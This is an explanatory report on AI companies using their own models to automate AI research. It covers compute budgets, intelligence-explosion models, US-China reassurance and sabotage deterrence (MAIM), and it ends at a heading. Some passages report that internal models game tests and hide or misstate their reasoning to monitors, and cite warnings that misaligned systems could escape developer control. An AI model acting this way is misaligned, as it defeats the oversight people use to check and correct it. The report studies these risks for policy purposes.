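# Internal Use of AI Models to Speed Up AI Research, and Whether Rival States Can Be Reassured About It

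## What is internal use of AI models for AI research?

Internal use of an AI model means running it inside the organisation that built it, whether or not the public can use it too. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, increasingly use them for their own research. The models write code, run experiments and check results for the people building the next generation. This is usually called automated AI research, whether AI systems do some or all of the work. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind GPT and Claude, both say the practice is growing quickly. It also concerns governments, because the United States and China compete in AI and a foreign government can see very little of how a company uses a model internally.

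Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, gave an early full statement of the problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). The paper argued that AI companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, which makes internal use a main source of both benefits and risks. It warned in particular that a system with goals its developers never intended could enter the research process and escape their control, or that a company could gain great power without outsiders noticing.

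Its definition is narrower than the one above, since it covers only models that are unavailable outside the company that developed them. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) kept that wording and singled out autonomous AI research as one of the most consequential uses of such a model. The wider definition is more useful for judging the speed of research, because an OpenAI engineer who writes training code with a model that anyone can buy is still using AI to build the next AI.

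### What a laboratory spends its compute on

Compute means the specialised chips used to develop and run AI models, and the processing done on them. Training uses compute to improve a model by changing its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs a finished model to produce output. A frontier laboratory needs compute for the final training runs that produce its named models, for the experiments that come before them, for serving customers, and now for its own research agents. An agent is a model set up to take many steps on its own, with tools such as a code editor.

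Final training runs take a small share of AI companies' research compute budgets. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments at various scales, basic research, and generating synthetic data (training material that models produce). At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% of $141 million and 12.3% of $216 million, respectively.

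These estimates have wide margins of error. The Chinese totals come from the companies' stock-market filings, while Epoch AI, the research group that published the analysis, estimated OpenAI's total from reports of its expenses. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a final run by dividing the number of arithmetic operations in it by the number a chip performs in an hour, assuming that ordinary training achieves 15 to 35% of the chip's peak speed. They then multiplied the result by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. By this method, one MiniMax video model could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Even if all three shares were doubled, most of the money would still go to finding out what works rather than to final runs.

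Serving customers doesn't take up most of the compute either, at least at Anthropic. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it to serve Claude users and most of it on research and development. The company's spending on compute and infrastructure grew from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

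The compute used by research agents is presumably counted in the research share, but a split this coarse doesn't show how much they use. Running an agent is inference, just as answering a customer is. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that the public should be able to track three things: how compute is allocated, what share of research AI performs, and how well people oversee the agents.

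### From an idea to the next model

Suppose a researcher suspects a model would learn mathematics faster if its training moved from easy problems to hard ones. A few years ago, the researcher would have spent days changing the training program and sorting the problems. Now a coding agent can search the company's code, write the change and check that it runs, while another model generates new problems and grades their difficulty. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and as a result contribute code faster and run more experiments.

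The team first trains one small model on the old ordering and another on the new, then compares their scores. If the new ordering wins, the team repeats the comparison at larger sizes, because improvements in small models often fade in bigger ones. Someone has to watch these runs for crashes and odd readings. Agents are good at this, but much worse at some of the surrounding engineering. According to OpenAI's November figures, summarised in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

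If the gain holds up, people decide whether to include the new ordering in the next final run, along with all the other changes that survived testing. After that run, the model is trained further, much of it through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and receives rewards for passing tests. AI can help here too, for example in designing the reward models that score the answers. The company's own staff then use the finished model to work on the next idea. It is harder to tell how much this loop speeds up progress overall, and OpenAI cautions that bottlenecks elsewhere will probably keep the overall pace below what one would expect from its counts of code and experiments.

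### Three degrees of automation

People hand over widely varying amounts of this work to AI models, and *automated AI research* can refer to any amount, so it helps to distinguish assistance, delegation and full autonomy. With assistance, the researcher designs the experiment on the ordering of problems and follows every step, while a model suggests code or finds a bug. The project would continue without the model, but more slowly.

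In delegation, a researcher gives an AI agent a whole project. The researcher might ask it to find out whether the new ordering helps at several model sizes, and get back code, results and a written conclusion. OpenAI calls such a system a "research intern", meaning one that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own measurements, OpenAI had such a system by September 2026. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says would also work under human supervision. OpenAI reports that, for now, people set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

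In fully autonomous research, AI systems would choose the questions, run the experiments, judge the results and decide what goes into the next model, without needing a person at any step. No company says it has reached this point.

Delegation and autonomy are harder to tell apart in a working laboratory than in theory. A researcher who approves two hundred agent proposals a day and reads almost none of them is formally in charge but provides little supervision. The model, chips and code might be identical under close supervision and under none, so telling the difference requires knowing what the people do. This is hard for a company's own managers, and much harder for anyone judging from another country.

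### Why models stay inside

An AI company's staff can normally use a new model for weeks or months before outsiders can. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattack, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Companies usually delay release so that staff can measure what the model can do, look for dangerous behaviour and correct faults. During that time, staff can also use the model for research, which gives the company a tool its competitors don't have.

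That advantage gives a company a motive to wait longer. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) argues that once models can do the work of engineers and researchers, selling access to them gives competitors the means to catch up. Its example of a tool kept in-house is Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on proprietary data and reserves for its own engineers. The argument rests mostly on incentives, and the article doesn't document a company that withheld a research model for this reason.

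However, releasing a model lets competitors train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to do this. If most research money is spent discovering what works, a competitor that learns the answer can reproduce the result for much less. But a company that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue that could help pay for its chips.

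Some models may never be released because their makers consider them too dangerous. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in Axios on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They said part of the problem is that reinforcement learning makes models better at gaming their tests. The most advanced models also sometimes omit their reasoning from the written record that human monitors read, or give a misleading version of it. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

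The people Axios spoke to are anonymous, and their accounts aren't enough to measure the gap between internal and public models. But some evidence of a gap is public. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Neither company disputed the general picture in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may slow down or hold back even if that hurts its own interests.

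Holding a dangerous model back protects the public from its misuse, but it also prevents a rival state's engineers from buying access and testing the model themselves, as they could with a public one. They have to rely on rumour, espionage, or what the company chooses to publish. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, regard internal models as a prime target for theft by states, partly because they may be well ahead of the public frontier in AI research itself. Domestic rules don't necessarily make up for the lack of outside scrutiny. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, found that American and European rules in 2025 concentrated on systems offered to outside users, and that ambiguity about the rules' scope could let internal systems escape the intended oversight.

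### Reassurance between rivals

States dealt with a related problem during the Cold War, when the first few days of a large military exercise in Europe looked much like preparation for an attack. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance. A commander who saw troops moving when and where the announcement had stated then had less reason to put his own forces on alert.

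Such a notice is a confidence-building measure, a step that reduces fear and misreading between states without limiting their arms. Its purpose was reassurance, which means giving a rival good reason to believe that one is not preparing to harm or dominate it. But a government planning an attack could have sent the same notice. The Stockholm agreement of 1986 therefore lowered the notice threshold to 13,000 troops and gave each state a limited right to inspect exercises on another's territory, which the host could not refuse. Such inspection is a form of verification, the methods by which one party gains justified confidence that another keeps its commitments.

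A military exercise is large, takes place outdoors, and is controlled by the government that notifies other states about it. Automated AI research happens inside data centres, on chips that may be serving customers at the same time, and in the United States private companies control it. The details that would convince a rival might also help it catch up. Can a state show a rival what its laboratories do with their own models under these conditions?

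## Why might a rival state fear this use more than others?

A foreign government might worry more about a company using its own model for AI research than about an AI-guided missile. That use harms nobody in itself, but the fear is that better models will do more of the research, which will yield even better models, so that a company or state that began slightly ahead pulls further ahead. It could then gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on its rivals, before they can respond. If the loop is strong enough, the result is an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress speeds up so much that years of advances take months or less.

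Rival governments can read this argument in the words of AI company leaders. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. The paper's authors include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

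Many researchers share the general concern, but fewer of them mention power. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Fear that it would speed up every other danger came up as a reason in 18 interviews, and fear that society would fail to keep up came up in 17. Only six researchers raised the concentration of power in one company, group or nation. The interviewers invited 182 people, many of them found through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so the sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously.

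### How research could feed on itself

AI models could give a frontier company far more research labor than the thousands of researchers it employs. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on a job of up to eight hours. That works out to the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million with a tenfold margin of error each way. The estimate depends on models having reached expert level, costing no more to run than today's, and spending all their time on research.

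A thousand times as many researchers would make progress less than a thousand times faster, because they would duplicate each other's work and the easy discoveries would run out. Economists measure how much extra effort helps with a number called the returns to research effort, or $r$. It is roughly the number of times software quality eventually doubles when research effort doubles.

Once AI does all the research, better software also means a larger workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many copies of a model that is twice as efficient. Let $r$ be the number of doublings in software efficiency that each doubling of the workforce produces. If $r$ is one half, doubling the workforce produces only half a doubling in software, which adds less to the workforce than the round before, and progress fades. If $r$ is exactly 1, the pace stays constant. If $r$ is above 1, each round adds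 more than the last and progress accelerates.

The model behind this is short:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is software quality and $E$ is research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With full automation, $E$ grows in proportion to $A$, so the growth rate of software is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. That rate rises as software improves only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, that is, if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1.

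Chan and colleagues take their values from earlier work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of $r$ range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. The averages across the three are 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$. With those values, each doubling of software quality makes progress about 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, about the current pace, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

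These estimates are uncertain. For two of the three subfields, the 90% interval around $r$ extends well below 1, in one case to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published papers. Their data also come from years in which compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress they credit to better ideas may have needed more chips. Other omissions, such as improvements made after a model's main training, could push $r$ up. The formula also can't hold for long, because with these values it gives infinite speed after about 19 months.

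A separate simulation by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, gives about a 60% chance of three or more years of AI progress happening in one year after automation, and about a 20% chance of ten or more. The authors say the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", but they take seriously the broad finding that a threefold speed-up over a year is easily possible and a thirtyfold one is not, without a new paradigm.

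### A follower eight months behind

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier in spring 2026. It ran nine benchmarks, two of them private, and found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only two months behind.

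Other estimates of the lag are shorter. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had ranked above a model that was Anthropic's flagship until June. But it performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyberattack tasks when UK AISI and CAISI (2026), the British and American testing institutes, tested it, so the choice of test evidently matters a great deal. The British institute had earlier put the lag of open models, which anyone can download, at four to seven months, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US congressman Ro Khanna (2026) wrote in August that Chinese models might be only three to six months behind. All these figures are based on models that outsiders can use, so none measures the gap between the models that the two countries' laboratories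 run internally.

The table shows what happens if a leader with an eight-month lead fully automates its research today and then follows the path that Chan and colleagues calculated. Progress is measured in months at today's pace. In one case, the follower continues at that pace. In the other, it automates in month 8, when it reaches the leader's current level, and then follows the same path.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's progress | Gap if the follower keeps today's pace | Gap if the follower automates too |
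|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 12.5 | 18 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 15 | 27 | 20 | 19 |
| 17 | 40.5 | 31 | 29 |

The gap hardly changes for the first eight months. It widens mostly in the last few months, so a government that waited for clear evidence that a rival was accelerating would get it late. By month 17 the leader's software is more than a hundred times as efficient as that of a follower that kept today's pace, up from about three and a half times at the start. Even if the leader stopped there, that follower wouldn't catch up until just over four years after the start.

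If the follower also automates its research, the gap barely narrows by month 17, because the follower's own acceleration has only begun. But the follower reaches the leader's month-17 level in month 25 instead of after four years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, explained the pattern in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage). He compared the two sides to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, although the second car stays three seconds behind.

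If both sides automate, the danger depends on what the leader could do in eight months that the follower couldn't later undo. Kokotajlo conjectured that the lead needed for dominance shrinks as progress speeds up. If a lead of thirty years was enough during the Industrial Revolution, four months to three years might be enough when progress is ten to a hundred times faster. He found this plausible but had no measurements to support it.

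### What could slow the loop

The most serious doubt concerns compute, because new ideas need testing and a million automated researchers may end up waiting for the same chips. Whitfill and Wu asked whether researchers and compute can replace each other. If they can, cleverer researchers make up for scarce chips by designing smaller and better experiments. Otherwise, compute limits research output however many researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find over time. In that case human researchers alone could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

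One study looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024 as chips became cheaper relative to wages. It estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, where a value above 1 means that one can readily replace the other. The basic model gave 2.58, which leaves an intelligence explosion possible. A second model assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which become more expensive as models grow. It gave an estimate of about zero, meaning that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

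The data are too limited to choose between the two. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and, lacking better figures, assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute. As they point out, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed. The ratio also doesn't fit Josh You's estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs in 2024. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments.

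A shortage of compute wouldn't necessarily reassure a rival. If the supply of chips limits how fast AI research moves, the country with more chips keeps its lead. The Washington think tank IFP recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend America's lead.

Training also takes time. A large run can last three months or more, but on the path in the table, the third doubling of software quality takes about two and a half months and the ninth about two weeks. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, showed that the time between generations limits the acceleration. Suppose a generation takes three months and each improvement leads to two of the same size in the next generation, after allowing for the growing difficulty. The effect can then double no faster than every three months, even with unlimited agents. Companies can avoid some of this delay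 by repeatedly improving a finished model or by training more efficiently, but nobody knows how much. Without such shortcuts, the doublings in the last rows of the table look much too fast.

Some tasks may also be hard to automate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains that let a company run more copies of a model from gains that let models do work that previously only people could do. More copies help little if people still have to do an essential part of the job. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 15 researchers distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate.

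Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a related limit. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Growth would spurt, then stall until AI started improving the other process too.

They also estimated how strong the loop was in September 2026. For it to sustain itself, a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated that each point had raised it by roughly 9% since coding agents appeared. By that calculation the loop was still too weak to sustain itself, but it was getting stronger, and they didn't rule out that it could cross the threshold soon.

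### Could the follower copy its way back?

Technological leads usually shrink because ideas spread, and Kokotajlo made this the main correction to his own earlier argument. If the leader discovers only a tenth of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public work, that work also helps its rivals, and its head start in time shrinks dramatically. Burtsev adds that shared improvements can make the whole field accelerate even when no single laboratory could do so alone, so copying may close the gap while also speeding up AI development overall.

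Internal use blocks distillation, one of the main ways to copy a model, because distillation requires the model's answers. A White House adviser has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's work. Today's lag of a few months arose while the leading companies were selling most of their best work, so it may be a poor guide to a period in which they keep that work to themselves. Theft, staff who change employers, and independent discovery would still spread some of that work.

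Stealing the model itself would help most. In the example, a thief with enough chips could immediately use a copy taken in month 15 for research and cut the lag from eight months to about two, although by month 17 the copy itself would be behind by more than 13 months of progress at today's pace. A government that trusts its spies therefore has less to fear from a rival's secret models than one that doesn't.

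### From better software to power over a rival

The step from a software lead to dominance over another state has the least evidence. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI could become much better at AI research and other easily checked work without improving nearly as fast at everything else.

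Nuclear weapons also make it harder to turn a lead in AI into a military advantage. A country with missiles on submarines can retaliate however good its opponent's software is, unless that software helps to find the submarines, cut their communications or shoot the missiles down. The opponent would still have to build and deploy sensors to find the submarines and interceptors to shoot down the missiles. Cyberattacks need much less manufacturing, so they are the most credible way for a lead of a few months to matter militarily.

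Economic dominance would take longer. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) simulated twenty years of competition between two economic blocs thousands of times, varying the assumptions. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. The leader ended up with at least a hundred times the follower's income in 39 to 62% of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. Nearly all of those extreme cases involved technology that improved itself, and the leader took about ten years on average to reach that income gap.

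The percentages are weak evidence of what is likely, because Sytsma drew the strength of the self-improvement loop evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, and any value above zero means that the leader's technological edge reinforces itself. Five runs in eight therefore had an intelligence explosion by assumption. The results for a follower that acts late are more useful. When the leader already had five times the follower's income, cutting the leader off from chips and other supplies prevented the hundredfold gap in at most 12% of the runs with an intelligence explosion. In the runs without one, the strongest version of the same policy prevented it 93% of the time.

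A government that believed these results would have a reason to act before it was sure. It could also be afraid without thinking all four steps were probable, because losing its independence would be bad enough to plan for even if the odds were modest.

### Why a promise of restraint carries little weight

The leader could promise never to use its advantage against anyone, but even a sincere promise may not help. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained that because war is costly, two states should normally be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail is that a state that is growing stronger can't bind its future self to keep the bargain, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

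Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war today, and each would lose 10 by fighting, even if it won. Fighting is then worth 40 to each, so both do better with an even split, worth 50. Now suppose that in a year one of them will have a 90% chance of winning. Fighting will then be worth nothing to the weaker state, so the stronger can demand almost everything. The stronger state can promise today to respect the even split, but no court will enforce that promise. The weaker state has to compare the 40 it can expect from fighting now with whatever its rival chooses to leave it later.

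In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that whether peace can hold depends on the size and speed of the shift in power. During a slow shift, the rising state can make concessions along the way that keep its rival better off at peace, but if the shift is large and fast compared with the costs of war, no concession it can offer now is enough. An intelligence explosion would be an extreme case, because it could compress a shift that normally takes decades into a year or two. Chan and colleagues warn that this prospect could lead rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. The best-known proposal for such action is to sabotage the leader's AI projects.

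Even if the leading state is honest about its present intentions, this problem remains, because its government may change, and so may its aims once it has more power. An American promise would also have to cover private companies that the government only partly controls.

However, past cases give some reason for calm. In the early 1960s, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first bomb test. They expected the balance of power to shift against them, but they didn't attack. States often tolerate a rival's rise because war is destructive and expensive and because forecasts of the rival's future strength are uncertain, and forecasts of an intelligence explosion are more uncertain than most.

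### Is another use more dangerous?

A rival state may fear automated AI research more than military use of AI, even though a model that picks targets or steers drones can kill people and automated research can't do so directly. An army has to buy the drones, train with them and station them somewhere, so a rival can usually count them and build defences. One new weapon also rarely changes what its owner will be able to do in every other field.

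Commercial use spreads its benefits more widely than internal use does, and customers abroad can buy access, but it can still entrench a leader. In Sytsma's simulations, the leader sometimes spent its AI income on more chips, which brought in more income, until the follower couldn't compete, even without an intelligence explosion. This took longer than it did with an intelligence explosion, and the follower could often still prevent it late in the process.

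Cyberattack is the best candidate for a use of AI that a rival state might fear more than faster AI research. Models can already help find and exploit weaknesses in software, but they cannot yet fully automate AI research. In a crisis, a government that suspected intruders in its warning or command systems might have minutes to decide whether it could still retaliate, and it might strike first out of fear. A research programme leaves months for talks. Cyber use therefore probably adds more to the risk of war in any given week.

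Automated research is more threatening to a rival over a longer period, mainly because it can produce the other capabilities. Limits on particular weapons would leave that ability in place. For example, a ban on AI cyberweapons would reassure nobody if one side kept a research system that could develop new ones within weeks of the ban's collapse.

All of this assumes the rival believes an intelligence explosion is possible. Participants in Field and colleagues' study who knew Chinese AI research reported widespread scepticism there in 2025. One professor from China described the country's AI companies as focused on applications and making money. That evidence comes from a handful of people, is more than a year old, and concerns researchers more than the officials who would decide how to respond. But a government that shared the researchers' doubts would have little reason to fear internal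 research more than cyberweapons, and American warnings about an intelligence explosion might change its mind.

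## How does deterrence by sabotage depend on knowing about it?

A government that takes an intelligence explosion seriously might try to stop a rival's project by force before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that fear of such attacks could keep the peace. It described a situation called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states hold back from bids for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage them.

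*Superintelligence Strategy* singles out an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research and development. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at a hundred times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would fit a decade of AI development into a year. If the developers kept control of the resulting AI, their state might gain a "strategic monopoly", enough power to overturn nuclear deterrence. If they lost control, which the paper considers highly likely in a recursion at full speed, the AI would endanger every country. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whichever outcome it expects.

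This definition leaves out the AI-assisted research companies do today. A foreign government would have to notice in time that people had stopped directing the work.

### From spying to missiles

The paper describes sabotage as a series of escalating steps. A state starts with espionage, then interferes covertly, for example by making a training run produce a disappointing model. Next come open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then missile strikes, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. If both sides know these steps in advance, a limited attack is less likely to look like the start of a war. The paper also proposes building data centres far from cities, and an understanding, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, that neither side will fortify them.

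They claim that this standoff is already the default. Large data centres can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and burying one would make construction take three to five times as long. A capable state can also easily spy on most AI companies. They think no treaty is necessary as long as states recognise their situation.

A data centre's vulnerability to sabotage deters its owners only if they believe that a rival would notice a recursion, judge it dangerous and attack. This condition is hard to meet. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast sabotage with nuclear deterrence, where an incoming missile is visible, its origin is clear, and enough of the victim's weapons survive to make retaliation almost certain.

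A game-theoretic model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much work retaliation does. Suppose a nuclear first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal with probability $\pi$ and wins a prize worth $V$. If it fails, the attacker suffers destruction $D$, and it pays a cost $I$ either way. Striking makes sense only if

$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With a 10% chance of success and a negligible $I$, the prize would have to be worth nine times the destruction. The paper argues that a race to human-level AI has no equivalent of the second strike, because the winner would dominate the loser completely. That is an extreme assumption, since the loser would still have nuclear weapons. But the contrast explains why information matters so much more to MAIM than to nuclear deterrence. A state can wait until the facts are clear before it retaliates, but it has to carry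 out sabotage before the harm occurs, when the facts are still in doubt.

### The demand for inspections

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to push states to reveal some of the missing information. A state that fears an attack has a reason to admit inspectors, so that its rival doesn't have to rely on spies alone. The rival can then tell a destabilising project from a data centre that only runs consumer services, and leave the data centre alone. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which states flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to check for hidden military deployments. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect for compliance and report on it without revealing secrets.

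The comparison with Open Skies is weak when the trigger for sabotage is internal use. An aerial photograph can show a missile launcher, but a data centre looks the same from the air whether its chips are serving customers or running research agents. A company can also switch chips from one job to the other without putting up a new building. Inspectors would have to see what the models are doing and how much people still direct them.

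The bargain is also circular, as *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to frontier AI development. A state is supposed to gain the access it needs to see a recursion by threatening to attack one, but the threat carries little weight if the state can't already see it. The state could instead threaten other data centres, or targets outside AI, until the rival lets inspectors in. MIRI says this appears to be unprecedented and that states have reason to resist blackmail. Such threats would also endanger the ordinary services that the inspections were meant to protect.

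The problem isn't completely circular, because the United States and China already spy on each other and so start with some information. Either government might gain a little access by making a vague threat, then use what it learned to make a more precise one. But both would know least at the beginning, and they would have to get through that stage without a mistaken attack.

### Mistakes in both directions

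Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives two examples of how a state could misjudge a rival's progress. In a false positive, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that China was surging ahead, and start sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. In a false negative, American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and China could reach superintelligence before anyone responds.

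Arnold traced these errors to four problems. First, chips, compute and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they don't reliably show a rival's progress, because better algorithms can replace some of the hardware. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than its American counterparts, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

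Progress may also come in bursts that end before an intelligence agency understands them. The work is spread across many organisations, with at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States alone, some at several sites. Finally, spying on this work can itself provoke a rival.

Chip counts still provide some evidence, because running thousands of AI researchers takes a lot of hardware. A country with few advanced chips probably isn't doing it. For a country with millions of chips, the count is little help. An agency that learned an American company had moved a large block of chips from customers to internal work couldn't tell from that alone whether the company was starting a recursion, generating training data, or testing a model before release.

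Two governments can also interpret the same evidence differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. It argues that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to attack in a crisis. Arnold described how this could escalate, since a state that expects an attack as soon as it looks close to superintelligence has a reason to attack first.

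### Would the threat deter anyone?

MIRI tested MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line, which is the act that triggers a response. The rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing it, the deterring state must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it is. The deterring state must also have credible means and credible will to carry out its threat, and the threatened harm must exceed what the rival stands to gain. Finally, the rival must respond to incentives. MIRI considers the red line MAIM's main weakness.

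Drawing the line at fully autonomous research would be late, because the dangerous capability would already exist and little time may remain before a state turns it into a decisive advantage. Companies also approach the line in small steps, such as OpenAI's move from coding assistants to its research intern, and no single step seems worth a war. A rival that had accepted the earlier steps would struggle to explain why the next one justified an attack.

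MIRI would draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Those are easier to monitor, but drawing the line there would also rule out many harmless uses of AI, and MIRI accepts losing some benefits. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep those benefits, so they have to rely on a line that is much harder to monitor.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND raised another objection: a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If losing the project is the only penalty, the state might as well try. Deterring it then requires threatening a further punishment, such as an attack on something else the state values, and that brings the two sides closer to war.

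In early 2026, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restated the group's other doubts, that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. The three had warned that, with each side watching the other for a moment that nobody can define, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

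A state threatened with sabotage can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could also do the reverse of what MAIM recommends, by fortifying its data centres, promising massive retaliation and making its progress hard to assess.

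Critics also doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Engineers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI's author had attended, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept advancing, only more slowly.

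A delay could be enough, though, if the leader's lead is short. In the example of an eight-month lead, eight months of disruption would let a follower that was also automating its research catch up. The leader would then have the same reason to sabotage the follower. Trading attacks might slow both sides, as it did in the war games, but the campaign would be long, and each attack between nuclear powers would carry some risk of escalation.

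### The case for recursion as a line

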